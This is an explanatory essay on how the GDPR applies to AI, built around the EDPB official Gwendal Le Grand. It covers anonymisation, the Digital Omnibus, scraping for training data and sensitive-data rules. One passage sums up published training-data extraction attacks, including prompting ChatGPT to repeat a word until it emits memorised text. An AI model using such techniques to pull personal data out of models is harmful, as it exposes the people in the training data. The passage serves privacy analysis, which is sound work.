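# Gwendal Le Grand on the GDPR as a framework for AI

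## Who Gwendal Le Grand is and what he argues

Gwendal Le Grand is a computer scientist and data-protection official. He is deputy head of the Secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's national data-protection authorities and issues common guidance. Part of his work is explaining publicly how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the processing of personal data, applies to artificial intelligence. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a separate regulation of AI systems and models that applies alongside the GDPR. Le Grand and the authorities he has worked for hold that the GDPR already governs much of what AI developers and users do.

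His own recorded remarks on AI come mainly from a French parliamentary hearing in March 2021 and an online discussion in July 2026. The detailed reasoning comes from the EDPB and the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, where he worked until 2021, so it can't all be attributed to him.

### Career and institutions

Le Grand received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Paris 6 in 2001 and started out as an associate professor in networking and security, according to *Gwendal Le Grand*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). He later directed technology and innovation at the CNIL, and on 15 June 2019 he became its deputy secretary-general, as MLex reported in *French data watchdog names Le Grand deputy secretary-general* (2019). He also coordinated the EDPB's technology subgroup and was its liaison to an international group that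 writes data-protection standards, according to the CNPEN, France's pilot national committee on digital ethics, on which he sat. In October 2021 he joined the EDPB as head of enforcement support and coordination. He has since become deputy head of its Secretariat, according to *Le Grand*, his speaker page for the CPDP conference.

A French law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL. Vallet (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données*, lists four tasks for it: to inform people and protect their rights, to help organisations comply, to anticipate new technology, and to inspect and punish. In 2021 Le Grand told the deputies that the CNIL had 225 staff, against 600 to 700 at its British counterpart (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Gwendal Le Grand*, 2021). He said it made about 300 formal inspections a year and had imposed some fifteen sanctions in 2020,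 worth about €139 million in total. Under the GDPR a fine can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, which has to seek agreement with the others. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute and its decision binds the lead authority. It first did so at the end of 2020, in a dispute between the Irish authority and its counterparts over Twitter. The national authorities vote on and adopt the EDPB's decisions and guidance. The Secretariat gives them legal support in drafting, runs their shared IT systems, organises their meetings and handles the press. Le Grand therefore helps to prepare and present the national authorities' collective positions, but does not vote on them.

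How binding the guidance is depends on its type. The CNIL's *What is the scope of the AI how-to sheets?* (2024) explains that its AI recommendations are not binding and that an organisation may depart from them on its own responsibility if it can justify the choice. EDPB guidelines are not legislation either, and courts have the last word on what the GDPR means. But the authorities that adopt the guidelines also carry out the inspections, so a company that ignores them should expect its regulator to object. An EDPB opinion requested by a national authority carries more weight. In *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*, Jambert and De Cicco (2025) note that national authorities must take "utmost account" of such an opinion in specific cases, and that a binding decision may follow. Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority requested, dates from December 2024 and is the EDPB's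 main general text on AI models.

Some documents on the EDPB's website have no official standing. For example, outside contractors wrote *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)* under the Support Pool of Experts, a programme in which Le Grand was closely involved. The page carries a notice that the document does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position.

### The terms of the law

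Suppose a company uses web scraping, the automated collection of web content, to copy millions of forum pages to train a chatbot. Many of the posts will be personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Collecting the posts, storing them and training on them all count as processing, which is any operation on personal data. Because the company decides why and how the data is processed, it is the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing.

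The controller needs at least one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest permits processing that is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party, unless the affected person's interests or rights outweigh it. Private companies that scrape for AI training often rely on this basis, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A forum user's post about an illness, a religion or a political opinion contains special category data. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, even if the controller has a lawful basis under Article 6.

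Even with a lawful basis, the company must follow two further rules. Purpose limitation requires it to collect data for stated purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation limits it to the personal data it needs for those purposes.

The company might replace every user name with a number and keep the list of names separately. The posts are then pseudonymised data, which someone can link to a person only by using the list. They remain personal data for anyone able to use it. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which do not relate to an identifiable person.

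### The 2021 hearing

Le Grand appeared on 25 March 2021 before a National Assembly inquiry into digital sovereignty, whose rapporteur was the deputy Philippe Latombe. Most of the session concerned cloud hosting, health data and the reach of American surveillance law, and AI came up twice. In his opening statement, Le Grand gave a general defence of the GDPR, and his later answer about AI builds on it.

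Le Grand began with the first article of the 1978 law, which requires computing to serve every citizen and forbids it to harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties. Forty years later, he told the deputies, the article was still a "compass" (*boussole*). He traced its principles through an EU directive of 1995 into the GDPR, which added new rights, larger fines and a reach beyond Europe's borders. His argument was that these principles, written before the web existed, had lasted through several generations of technology, so there was some reason to expect them to last through another. This leaves open how clearly such general principles apply to a new technology.

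He also described the GDPR as a law that scales with risk, measured by the volume and sensitivity of the data. He then simplified this to say that the more important an organisation is in the digital world, the more obligations it has. The simplified version is less precise than the law, because a small clinic with medical files can have heavier duties than a large shop with delivery addresses.

Le Grand argued that the pandemic showed the GDPR was flexible. It had "passed the test" of the health crisis because it prevented the misuse of sensitive data and still let governments process and share such data in exceptional conditions. More than 90% of the Covid studies involving human subjects went ahead without submitting a file to the CNIL, since they followed one of its standard methodologies. Of the projects that did need authorisation, nearly half got it in under two days. These are the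 CNIL's own figures, and they come from a field where it already had standard methodologies in place. AI developers had no equally settled guidance to follow, and the CNIL announced its programme of work on training databases only in January 2023.

The first exchange on AI concerned Watson, an IBM system that helped sales staff answer clients. Latombe asked whether it gave American authorities access to European data. Le Grand replied that it did if Watson itself processed the data, perhaps on servers in the United States, but not if a European controller outside American jurisdiction ran Watson as software on its own systems. His answer depended on who processed the data and where, as it would have for ordinary software such as a payroll program.

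Latombe later asked which technologies, such as AI, might leave the CNIL feeling disarmed, and which legal changes it urgently needed. Le Grand answered that "we are not disarmed" in the face of AI, but that the technology calls for better "interregulation", meaning cooperation between the regulators of different sectors. He pointed to the CNIL's 2017 report on algorithms and AI and its 2019 report on facial recognition. He said the CNIL's technical expertise allowed it to understand these systems and to regulate them by applying the GDPR's "technologically neutral principles". He named no new law that AI required. The European Commission proposed the AI Act the following month.

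### The CNIL's guidance after his departure

Almost all of the CNIL's practical guidance on AI dates from after Le Grand left. Its AI web section went online on 5 April 2022, with a self-assessment guide for organisations. The CNIL's *AI* (2022), a compliance page dated 21 September, applied the GDPR's principles to AI systems one by one. On 26 January 2023 the CNIL set up an AI department of five people (CNIL, 2023). The department belonged to the technology directorate, which Le Grand had once led, but Bertrand Pailhès had been technology director since 2019.

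The CNIL put its first how-to sheets, on building training datasets, out for consultation in October 2023. By April 2024 it had finished eight sheets, which Leautier and Artola (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle : les premières recommandations de la CNIL*, presented to professionals in a webinar. In June 2025 the CNIL (2025) answered the comments it had received on its legitimate-interest sheets. According to the CNIL's *AI* (2025), it completed the set on 22 July with texts on AI models, security and the annotation of training data. An overview page followed in January 2026.

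Le Grand shares the approach of these texts, and he was a senior official at the CNIL when it published the 2019 report he cited to the deputies, but he did not write the recommendations. He was also a member of the digital ethics committee, the CNPEN, in 2020 (CNPEN, 2022). The committee replied to the European Commission's white paper on AI, and in 2023 it published an opinion on generative AI that called for mandatory watermarks in generated text (CNPEN, 2023). The reply and the opinion are collective documents, so they are weak evidence of his own views.

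### The July 2026 discussion

Le Grand made his fullest public comments on AI in a LinkedIn Live broadcast with Joe Jones, the IAPP's director of research and insights. The recording is Jones and Le Grand's *Latest EDPB guidelines*, and Lexie White's *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines* reports the main points. Two draft EDPB guidelines prompted the broadcast. One deals with anonymisation, on which the authorities had last issued guidance in 2014, before the EU adopted the GDPR. The other, which the EDPB adopted on 7 July, covers private organisations that scrape the web, or hire someone else to scrape it, to train generative AI. Both drafts were open for public comment until 30 October.

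Le Grand was there to explain the drafts on the EDPB's behalf, and by "we" he meant the EDPB. EU institutions were then negotiating the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of proposed changes to EU digital law, including the GDPR. He said the EDPB supported the package but had advised against any change to the definition of personal data. He had also defended the existing text in 2021, when he told the deputies that Europe's authorities considered the GDPR solid and worth keeping, and wanted more cooperation and more resources to apply it. The cooperation he had asked for on AI was now partly under way, as the EDPB was preparing joint guidelines with the European AI Office on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

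In White's account, Le Grand took it as given that the GDPR applies to AI training and talked about how to comply.

### The argument in premises

Le Grand has not set out his case as a formal argument. Put together from his remarks and from the guidance of the two institutions, it runs like this:

1. Developing and using AI often involves processing personal data.
2. The GDPR's rules do not depend on the technology that does the processing.
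3. Organisations can follow those rules in practice when they build and use AI.
4. So existing law already regulates much of AI.

He states only the second premise in his own words, in the 2021 answer about technologically neutral principles. Recital 15 of the GDPR supports him, since it calls for protection that does not depend on the techniques used. In its 2022 compliance page, the CNIL likewise found "fundamentally" no difference between an AI system and other processing of personal data, though it noted some specific points that need care. Neutral rules can still fit a technology badly. In a July 2026 note, the CNIL (2026) took the view that AI agents, which carry out chains of tasks with growing autonomy, put the GDPR's basic principles under strain, though the principles remain essential.

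Le Grand's first premise, that training data contain personal data, has to be inferred from his 2026 comments on scraping, which make no sense without it. The CNIL stated it explicitly when it created its AI department, saying that these systems run on large amounts of data, "very often personal data". "Often" is accurate, because a model trained only on weather measurements or protein structures may involve no personal data.

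He supports the third premise only in part. In 2026 he listed measures that developers can take, such as filtering and synthetic data, but conceded that no safeguard is certain to keep sensitive data out. Years earlier, as the CNIL's technology director, he told Silicon Luxembourg that the constant revision GDPR compliance demands "can become a strength" for a company, but he was talking about the law in general. The CNIL asserts the premise outright in its overview page, *AI system development* (2026), which calls it false that the GDPR would prevent AI innovation in Europe, just after acknowledging that developers often find the law hard to apply, especially when training models. A regulator's assurance that its own rules are workable is weak evidence, and evidence of what developers manage to do in practice would be better.

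The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. If nobody could comply, the GDPR would still govern the training of AI on personal data, but would in effect ban it. Critics who call the law unworkable are therefore disputing whether it is a good framework for AI, and can accept that it applies. The CNIL has gone further than Le Grand in praising the framework. When it released its first how-to sheets, it described the GDPR in *Artificial intelligence* as "an innovative and protective framework for AI". The closest Le Grand has come is "we are not disarmed", which he coupled with a request for help from other regulators. He had reason to ask, because the GDPR protects people with regard to their data, and an AI system can do harm without processing personal data, for example by writing malware or misjudging the load on a bridge.

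## What the GDPR covers in AI and what it leaves out

Le Grand's first premise, that AI often involves personal data, depends on which data count as personal rather than anonymous. A company that trains a chatbot on forum posts is plainly processing personal data, but one that trains a diagnostic model on hospital records without names may or may not be. If it is not, the GDPR does not apply to the training.

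### Anonymity depends on who holds the data

In the July 2026 broadcast, Le Grand explained that whether data is identifiable depends on how likely identification is, and that this likelihood varies with who holds the data. White quotes him as saying that anonymity "has to be assessed from each relevant entity's perspective", which is almost the same wording as in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) calls this a "relative" approach.

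Under the draft, data are personal for an organisation if they relate to a person whom it can identify by means it is reasonably likely to use. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently, and it does not require a name. In the EDPB's example, a street camera shows several people in black suits and several walking dogs, but only one person doing both, so that description identifies them. For data to count as anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. It is insignificant if identification would be impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or would break a law that the people involved can be expected to obey.

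Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key, and sends the coded records to an AI developer that wants to predict surgical complications. The records are still personal data for the hospital, which can look up any code. If the developer, which has no key, decides for itself what to do with the records, then whether they are personal data for the developer depends on its own ability to identify patients, as in the EDPB's similar example of a hospital and an independent research institute.

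Records are not anonymous just because the developer lacks the key. A birth year, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may together fit only one person, and the developer could match them against a news report or hire a specialist to do it. A contract clause forbidding re-identification reduces the risk only a little, since the parties can change or ignore it. If the remaining likelihood of re-identification is insignificant, the records are anonymous in the developer's hands.

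Small changes to the arrangement reverse this result. If the developer trains the model on the hospital's behalf, the records are assessed from the hospital's perspective and are personal data for both. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. If the developer is reasonably likely to pass the records to an insurer that may be able to identify the patients, the records become personal data for the insurer and indirectly for the developer. Data found to be anonymous can also become personal data when another dataset leaks or re-identification techniques improve. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster, so progress in AI may bring more data under the GDPR.

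### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

The draft builds on *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), a judgment the EU's Court of Justice gave on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key that linked the codes to people. Some of those people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The SRB replied that the comments were anonymous to Deloitte, so it had no transfer of personal data to disclose.

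The Court accepted that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, but it rejected the SRB's defence. A controller's duty to inform people of who will receive their data arises when it collects the data, and at that point the comments were personal data for the SRB. By the same reasoning, the hospital has to tell its patients about the developer even if the developer cannot identify them. The hospital also needs a lawful basis and an exception under Article 9 to anonymise the records.

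Under the ruling, a controller therefore keeps its own duties even if it codes the data before sharing them. But if the records are anonymous for the developer, patients have no GDPR rights against the developer and cannot easily check whether the records were correctly assessed as anonymous.

### Two ways to assess anonymity

The EDPB offers three criteria for testing whether a dataset is anonymous. "No Record Isolation" means that no combination of attributes belongs to a single person. "No Linkage" means that nobody can match a person's record with another record about them elsewhere. "No Inference" means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. An organisation can treat data that meet all three criteria as anonymous. If the data fail any of them, the organisation has to analyse the data further, and they may still be anonymous.

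An organisation can apply the criteria in a contextual or a simplified way. In the contextual assessment, it works out what each relevant party could do, including the developer, its staff, and perhaps a hacker or an investigative journalist. This follows the legal standard most closely, but it is hard to do well because the assessor may not know that some party holds a database that could be used to identify people in the records. In the simplified assessment, the organisation ignores the differences between parties and assumes that if a means of identification exists, someone with the data could use it.

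Le Grand said the simplified approach lets an organisation "voluntarily shift the risk from false positives to false negatives". A false positive is a dataset that the organisation wrongly declares anonymous, and a false negative is an anonymous dataset that it treats as personal. He accepted that organisations would sometimes apply the GDPR to data outside its scope, in return for greater confidence when they do call data anonymous. This could be a considerable burden for the hospital's developer, which would have to find a lawful basis and meet a controller's other duties for records the law may not cover. The EDPB does not require organisations to be this cautious. A complainant cannot use a failed simplified test as proof that data are personal, and an organisation can start with the simplified test and move to the contextual one if it finds a possible attack.

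The organisation that stands to gain from a finding of anonymity usually makes the assessment itself. The EDPB wants it to document the process and keep the record, but this protects people only if an authority reads the record.

### When a trained model is anonymous

A trained model consists of numerical parameters, not records about people. Hamburg's data-protection authority concluded in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model therefore stores no personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB declined to adopt that as a general rule. In its view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, given all the means someone might reasonably use, that data about people in the training set could be extracted directly from the model or obtained through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities have to judge this case by case. Some models fail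 this test by design, such as one tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that person.

The difficulty is that a model can memorise parts of its training text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to predict that text better, and some passages end up encoded closely enough for the model to reproduce them word for word. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability, and checked them against the training data. They recovered hundreds of verbatim passages, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some of the passages came from a single document. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to emit training text by asking it to repeat one word forever, and recovered more than 10,000 passages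 for about $200. OpenAI's training of the chatbot to behave as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Those models are old, and the results give no rate for current ones, but they are good evidence that parameters can contain personal data.

A model can also reveal something about a person without having memorised anything about them. The EDPB's draft includes a way to distinguish this from memorisation. Let *D* be a dataset that includes John Smith's records, *D′* the same dataset without them, and *A* the process that turns a dataset into an output. If *A(D)* and *A(D′)* support the same conclusion about Smith equally well, the conclusion comes from the population at large and not from his data.

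For a model, *A* is the training. If the hospital developer's model predicts Smith's risk of complications just as well without his record, it has learned a general pattern. If it can output his diagnosis only when his record was in the training set, it contains data about him. The EDPB treats models as open to this kind of inference, since a user can prompt them with known facts about a person to get new ones. The comparison is clear in principle but expensive for a large model, because the developer would have to train it again without that person's data. Developers are more likely to rely on simulated attacks, which can show that a model leaks personal data but can't prove that it never will.

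The CNIL turned the opinion into practical steps in July 2025. It expects a developer that has trained a model on personal data to analyse whether anyone could extract that data, normally by running test attacks on the model, and to keep the results for the authority. It also accepts that the use of a system can fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it is not anonymous, provided that access limits and filters make extraction through the system very unlikely. This resembles the hospital example, because the company that holds the parameters may have duties that a customer who can only send queries does not.

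Even if a developer shows that its model is anonymous, the GDPR still covered the training. It applies again when a user types a colleague's details into the system, or when the system produces a true or invented statement about a real person. The first premise therefore holds for much of AI even if many models turn out to be anonymous. It is weakest for a developer that receives well-anonymised records and trains a narrow model on them.

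### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would change what the GDPR covers. It has clauses on AI training and sensitive data, but its most far-reaching change to the GDPR is the revised definition of personal data in Article 4. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer be personal data for a controller that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A new Article 41a would let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations.

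Much of this seems to match what the Court had already decided, and the IAPP reported that the Commission said it wanted to take account of that case law. Supporters want it written into the statute so that companies can rely on it without studying judgments and guidelines. When a Council draft dropped the new definition, the D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven EU countries, protested that this put some of the package's main simplification aims at risk. Their objection has some merit, because the contextual assessment requires a lot of judgement from a small company.

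But the Commission's proposal goes further than the judgment. Data would not become personal for their holder merely because a possible later recipient could identify someone, whereas under the case law that the EDPB applies in its draft, they do if the transfer is reasonably likely. The hospital developer that expects to sell its records to an insurer would be subject to the GDPR on the Court's reading, but could argue under the proposal that it was not.

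Le Grand reported the EDPB's objection in the broadcast. The EDPB set it out in a joint opinion with the EDPS, in which the two bodies warned of the consequences for pseudonymised data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected more broadly in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that a change would have effects well beyond the GDPR, because other EU digital laws borrow its definition and the definition also sets the reach of the privacy and data-protection rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. National delegations also questioned how the definition would cope with improving means of identification, and the powers that Article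 41a would give the Commission, according to a paper from the Council of the EU.

The governments dropped the new definition from their draft in February 2026 and left it out of the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October. Their text keeps the current definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. The EDPB would help to define what counts as proper pseudonymisation. Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the definition stays the same only on the surface and that the new rules are meant to make AI training easier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

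The European Parliament has yet to settle its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and the institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading Parliament's work, has said the definition should stay as it is. The Commission's definition looks unlikely to survive, since the Council and a lead negotiator in Parliament both oppose it. A coalition also argued in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, published by the French human-rights league LDH on 19 November 2026, that the package would weaken fundamental rights and make the law less certain. For now, the existing definition applies, together with the Court's reading of it.

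### Harms without personal data

Some harms will stay outside the GDPR whichever definition prevails. For example, a city might give an AI system anonymous passenger counts, and the system might recommend closing the bus routes in a poor district. The residents may suffer badly from the decision, but the GDPR gives them no remedy because nobody has processed their personal data.

Information about a group can be personal data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager sees only the totals from a staff survey, which show that no one on the team scored the company culture above three out of five. The manager then knows that every member is critical of it, so the totals relate to each of them.

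In another example, a bank searches anonymised records of old loans and finds a combination of attributes common among people who failed to repay. It then applies this pattern to a new applicant. The prediction about the applicant is personal data, even though the old records can stay anonymous. The applicant can use the GDPR to ask about that prediction, but the regulation gives much less help to people who share those attributes and want to contest the pattern itself.

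The CNIL described this gap in its 2017 report on algorithms and AI, which it wrote after a public debate on their ethics. It noted that data-protection law covers algorithms only where they process personal data, and deals with their effects on individuals more than their collective effects. The CNIL therefore proposed a principle of fairness (*loyauté*) for every algorithm, whether or not it uses personal data. Designers would owe fairness to users, as citizens as well as consumers, and to communities and collective interests that the algorithm might affect. A second principle, vigilance, would require everyone involved to keep questioning how a system behaves. The report also called for a national platform to audit algorithms.

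This report, which Le Grand cited to the deputies in 2021, identifies harms that the CNIL could not address with the GDPR alone.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act fills part of the gap because it applies whether or not a system uses personal data. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring and credit. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks to society. A model that helps people write malware can therefore fall under the AI Act even if it contains no personal data. The city's bus planner might escape both laws, since the AI Act places few duties on systems outside its listed categories.

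Where the GDPR and the AI Act both apply, they regulate different things. If an employer buys an AI tool to rank job applicants, the employer is the controller of the applicants' data under the GDPR. It needs a lawful basis, has to inform the applicants, and may fully automate significant decisions only in limited cases. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the tool's provider must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias and make human oversight possible, while the employer must use the tool as instructed and monitor it. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so complying with one does not excuse anyone from complying with the other.

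The two laws can also conflict. To check whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the provider may need data on ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids it to process. The EU's legislators saw this conflict and supplemented the GDPR's technologically neutral rules with one written for AI. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 allows such processing for high-risk systems under strict conditions.

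The AI Act is changing. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was meant partly to delay the Act's high-risk rules. Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026 and Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament Think Tank's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EDPB and the European AI Office had not finished their joint guidelines by July 2026, so companies like the employer and its supplier had no common guidance.

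## The legal basis for scraping training data

A company that scrapes the web to train a model needs a lawful basis, and it can rarely obtain consent because it has no contact with most of the people whose posts it collects. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB also says that posting on an open page is not consent to AI training, according to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026). That leaves legitimate interest, and the CNIL reached the same view in its recommendations of 19 June 2025, as Inside Privacy's *CNIL publishes recommendations on legitimate interest as a legal basis* reports.

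Public comment on the draft, Guidelines 03/2026, closed on 30 October 2026. In mid-November the EDPB still listed only version 1.0 on its website, so the details may change. The draft covers private companies that scrape data for generative AI, pay someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset someone has already scraped. It doesn't cover public bodies, or data brokers that scrape without intending to train a model themselves.

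### Legitimate interest on a health forum

Suppose a company scrapes a public forum where people with chronic illnesses compare symptoms and drugs, and trains a language model on the posts. Most users write under pseudonyms, but many mention their age, town or employer. The company can rely on legitimate interest only if it has a legitimate interest, it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and the users' interests and rights do not override it.

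The company, like most developers, should have little trouble showing a legitimate interest. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and real rather than speculative. Developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify, but keeping the posts in case they are useful for some future product would not. Under the 2026 draft, a developer that has not yet decided what a general-purpose model is for can cite a broader objective, such as commercial development or research.

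Necessity is harder to show. The company has to establish that the posts would serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would serve it just as well. If it only wants a model that writes fluent French, it doesn't need posts from a health forum, because less sensitive text would do. It has a better case if the model is meant to understand how patients describe symptoms in everyday words, which medical textbooks seldom record. Even then, it doesn't need to know who the patients are, so it should remove or replace names, towns and employers before training.

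The company must then balance its interest against the effect on the users. Health information weighs heavily in the users' favor, as do the number of people affected and the presence of children. The EDPB also warns that indiscriminate scraping can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. On this forum, a patient could stop asking whether a side effect is dangerous.

Much also depends on what users could reasonably expect, which the forum's rules affect. According to PPC Land, the draft contrasts two platforms. One is open to all, does not forbid scraping, and warns users that others may scrape their posts, so they can reasonably expect scraping. The other forbids AI use, and uses CAPTCHA tests to block crawlers and a robots.txt file to ask them to stay away. Its users cannot reasonably expect AI training, even if a scraper gets through. The scraping company can't create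 that expectation just by mentioning training in its own privacy policy, because forum users have no reason to read it.

The CNIL also considers how accessible the data are, what restrictions the site imposes, and what kind of site it is, according to Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France*. It recommends a list of sites to exclude by default, and Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system* gives health forums as an example. A company that scraped such a forum anyway would have to justify its choice.

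Safeguards can tip a close balancing test in the company's favour if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Deleting data the company never needed does not count. Waiting several months between collection and training so that users can object might count, as might letting anyone opt out without giving a reason or testing whether the model has memorised posts. In one of the draft's examples, a developer that uses only open pages where people clearly made their content public, excludes copyrighted material, guards against memorisation and discloses its sources will generally pass the test. A developer will fail it if it trains a voice generator on public recordings without extra protection.

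The company very probably has no legal basis under Article 6 if the forum blocks scraping. It has an arguable case if the forum is open and has warned its users, and if the company removes identifying details and offers an opt-out.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects to giving filters this much weight. An output filter hides the data but leaves them in the model's parameters, so the test may end up measuring the developer's effort instead of the effect on people. This criticism is fair if a filter is treated as a complete remedy. But disclosure is a large part of the harm, and a patient is better off if nobody can get the model to reveal a diagnosis. The weight given to a filter should depend on how well it resists attempts to get around it.

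Privacy World also notes that data-protection authorities are poorly placed to judge whether the copyright condition in the draft's example is met. To decide whether the company infringed the forum's rights, an authority might need licences and contracts it does not have, and civil courts normally handle such disputes.

### When the training was unlawful

If a company has trained a model without a lawful basis, national authorities decide case by case what to do. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB lists fines, temporary limits on processing, and erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset as possible measures. If partial erasure is impossible, an authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The authority can consider whether retraining the model would solve the problem.

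How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the company that trained the model also runs it, the unlawful training counts against any legitimate interest the company claims in running it. If a hospital licenses such a model, the hospital should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. If the company has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful.

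A company could therefore train a model unlawfully, anonymise it and keep profiting from it. Authorities can still punish the original processing, but this reduces the incentive to break the law only if they use that power. The Opinion gives them wide discretion, and the digital-rights campaigner Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal warned in Euronews (2024) that this could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

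National law adds to the variation. Italy's data-protection code, for instance, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules. The Italian authority, the Garante, brought the best-known European case on AI training. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate lawful basis, had not informed people properly, and lacked adequate age checks. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign, but did not order OpenAI to delete the model.

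OpenAI appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the decision in March 2026. Only the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, can review that judgment, and only on points of law. The case did not settle whether legitimate interest can cover scraping. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began. The Garante also sent the file to the Irish authority, which had become OpenAI's lead regulator during the investigation.

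### Sensitive data and the search-engine ruling

Even if legitimate interest covers the scraping, the company also needs an exception under Article 9 for the health data. One exception is explicit consent, which the company cannot realistically get. Another covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It might apply to what a user writes about her own illness under her real name on an open page, but not to what she writes about her mother's diagnosis, and a crawler cannot reliably distinguish the two.

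Most large scrapes face this problem on a smaller scale, since people mention their health, religion and politics all over the web. Le Grand conceded in the July 2026 broadcast that it is "quite difficult to have 100% assurance" of avoiding such data, whatever the safeguards. Large-scale scraping would be unlawful if Article 9 applied strictly to every such mention. Le Grand and the EDPB try to avoid this result by relying on *GC and Others v CNIL* (C-136/17), a September 2019 Court of Justice judgment about search engines.

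Four people had asked Google to remove links that appeared when someone searched for their names. One link led to an article that mentioned a man's role in the Church of Scientology, and others led to reports of a conviction for sexually assaulting children. Google refused, the CNIL declined to order removal, and the four took the CNIL to court.

The Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator does not write the pages it links to and cannot check them all in advance, so its duty begins after the processing has started, when a person asks it to remove a link. It must then normally comply unless, for example, the person manifestly made the data public or the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information.

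White reports that Le Grand applied the same reasoning to AI. He said "incidental and residual" collection of sensitive data for training is not unlawful if the controller takes certain measures to prevent its dissemination. The EDPB is more cautious in the draft, where it says only that the ruling "can be relevant" and calls for a case-by-case analysis. Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements* sets out the four conditions:

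1. The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
2. The controller collects sensitive data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether the scrape will include such data, and so to avoid collecting them.
4. The controller does what it can to prevent both the collection and the spread of such data.

The controller must be able to prove that it meets all four. It must set up filters before collection, delete any sensitive data it finds, and monitor the finished model's output.

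Lawyers disagree about what a controller gains by meeting the conditions. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* takes the draft to mean that residual processing without an Article 9 exception is not necessarily unlawful. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* stresses that even incidental processing remains prohibited without an exception, though a controller may be able to justify it under the ruling. The draft can be read either way because the EDPB first requires an exception for scraping that involves sensitive data, then discusses the ruling as a way to deal with incidental collection. Robert Bateman, on the *Privacy Partnership Podcast*, treats the passage as a "loophole".

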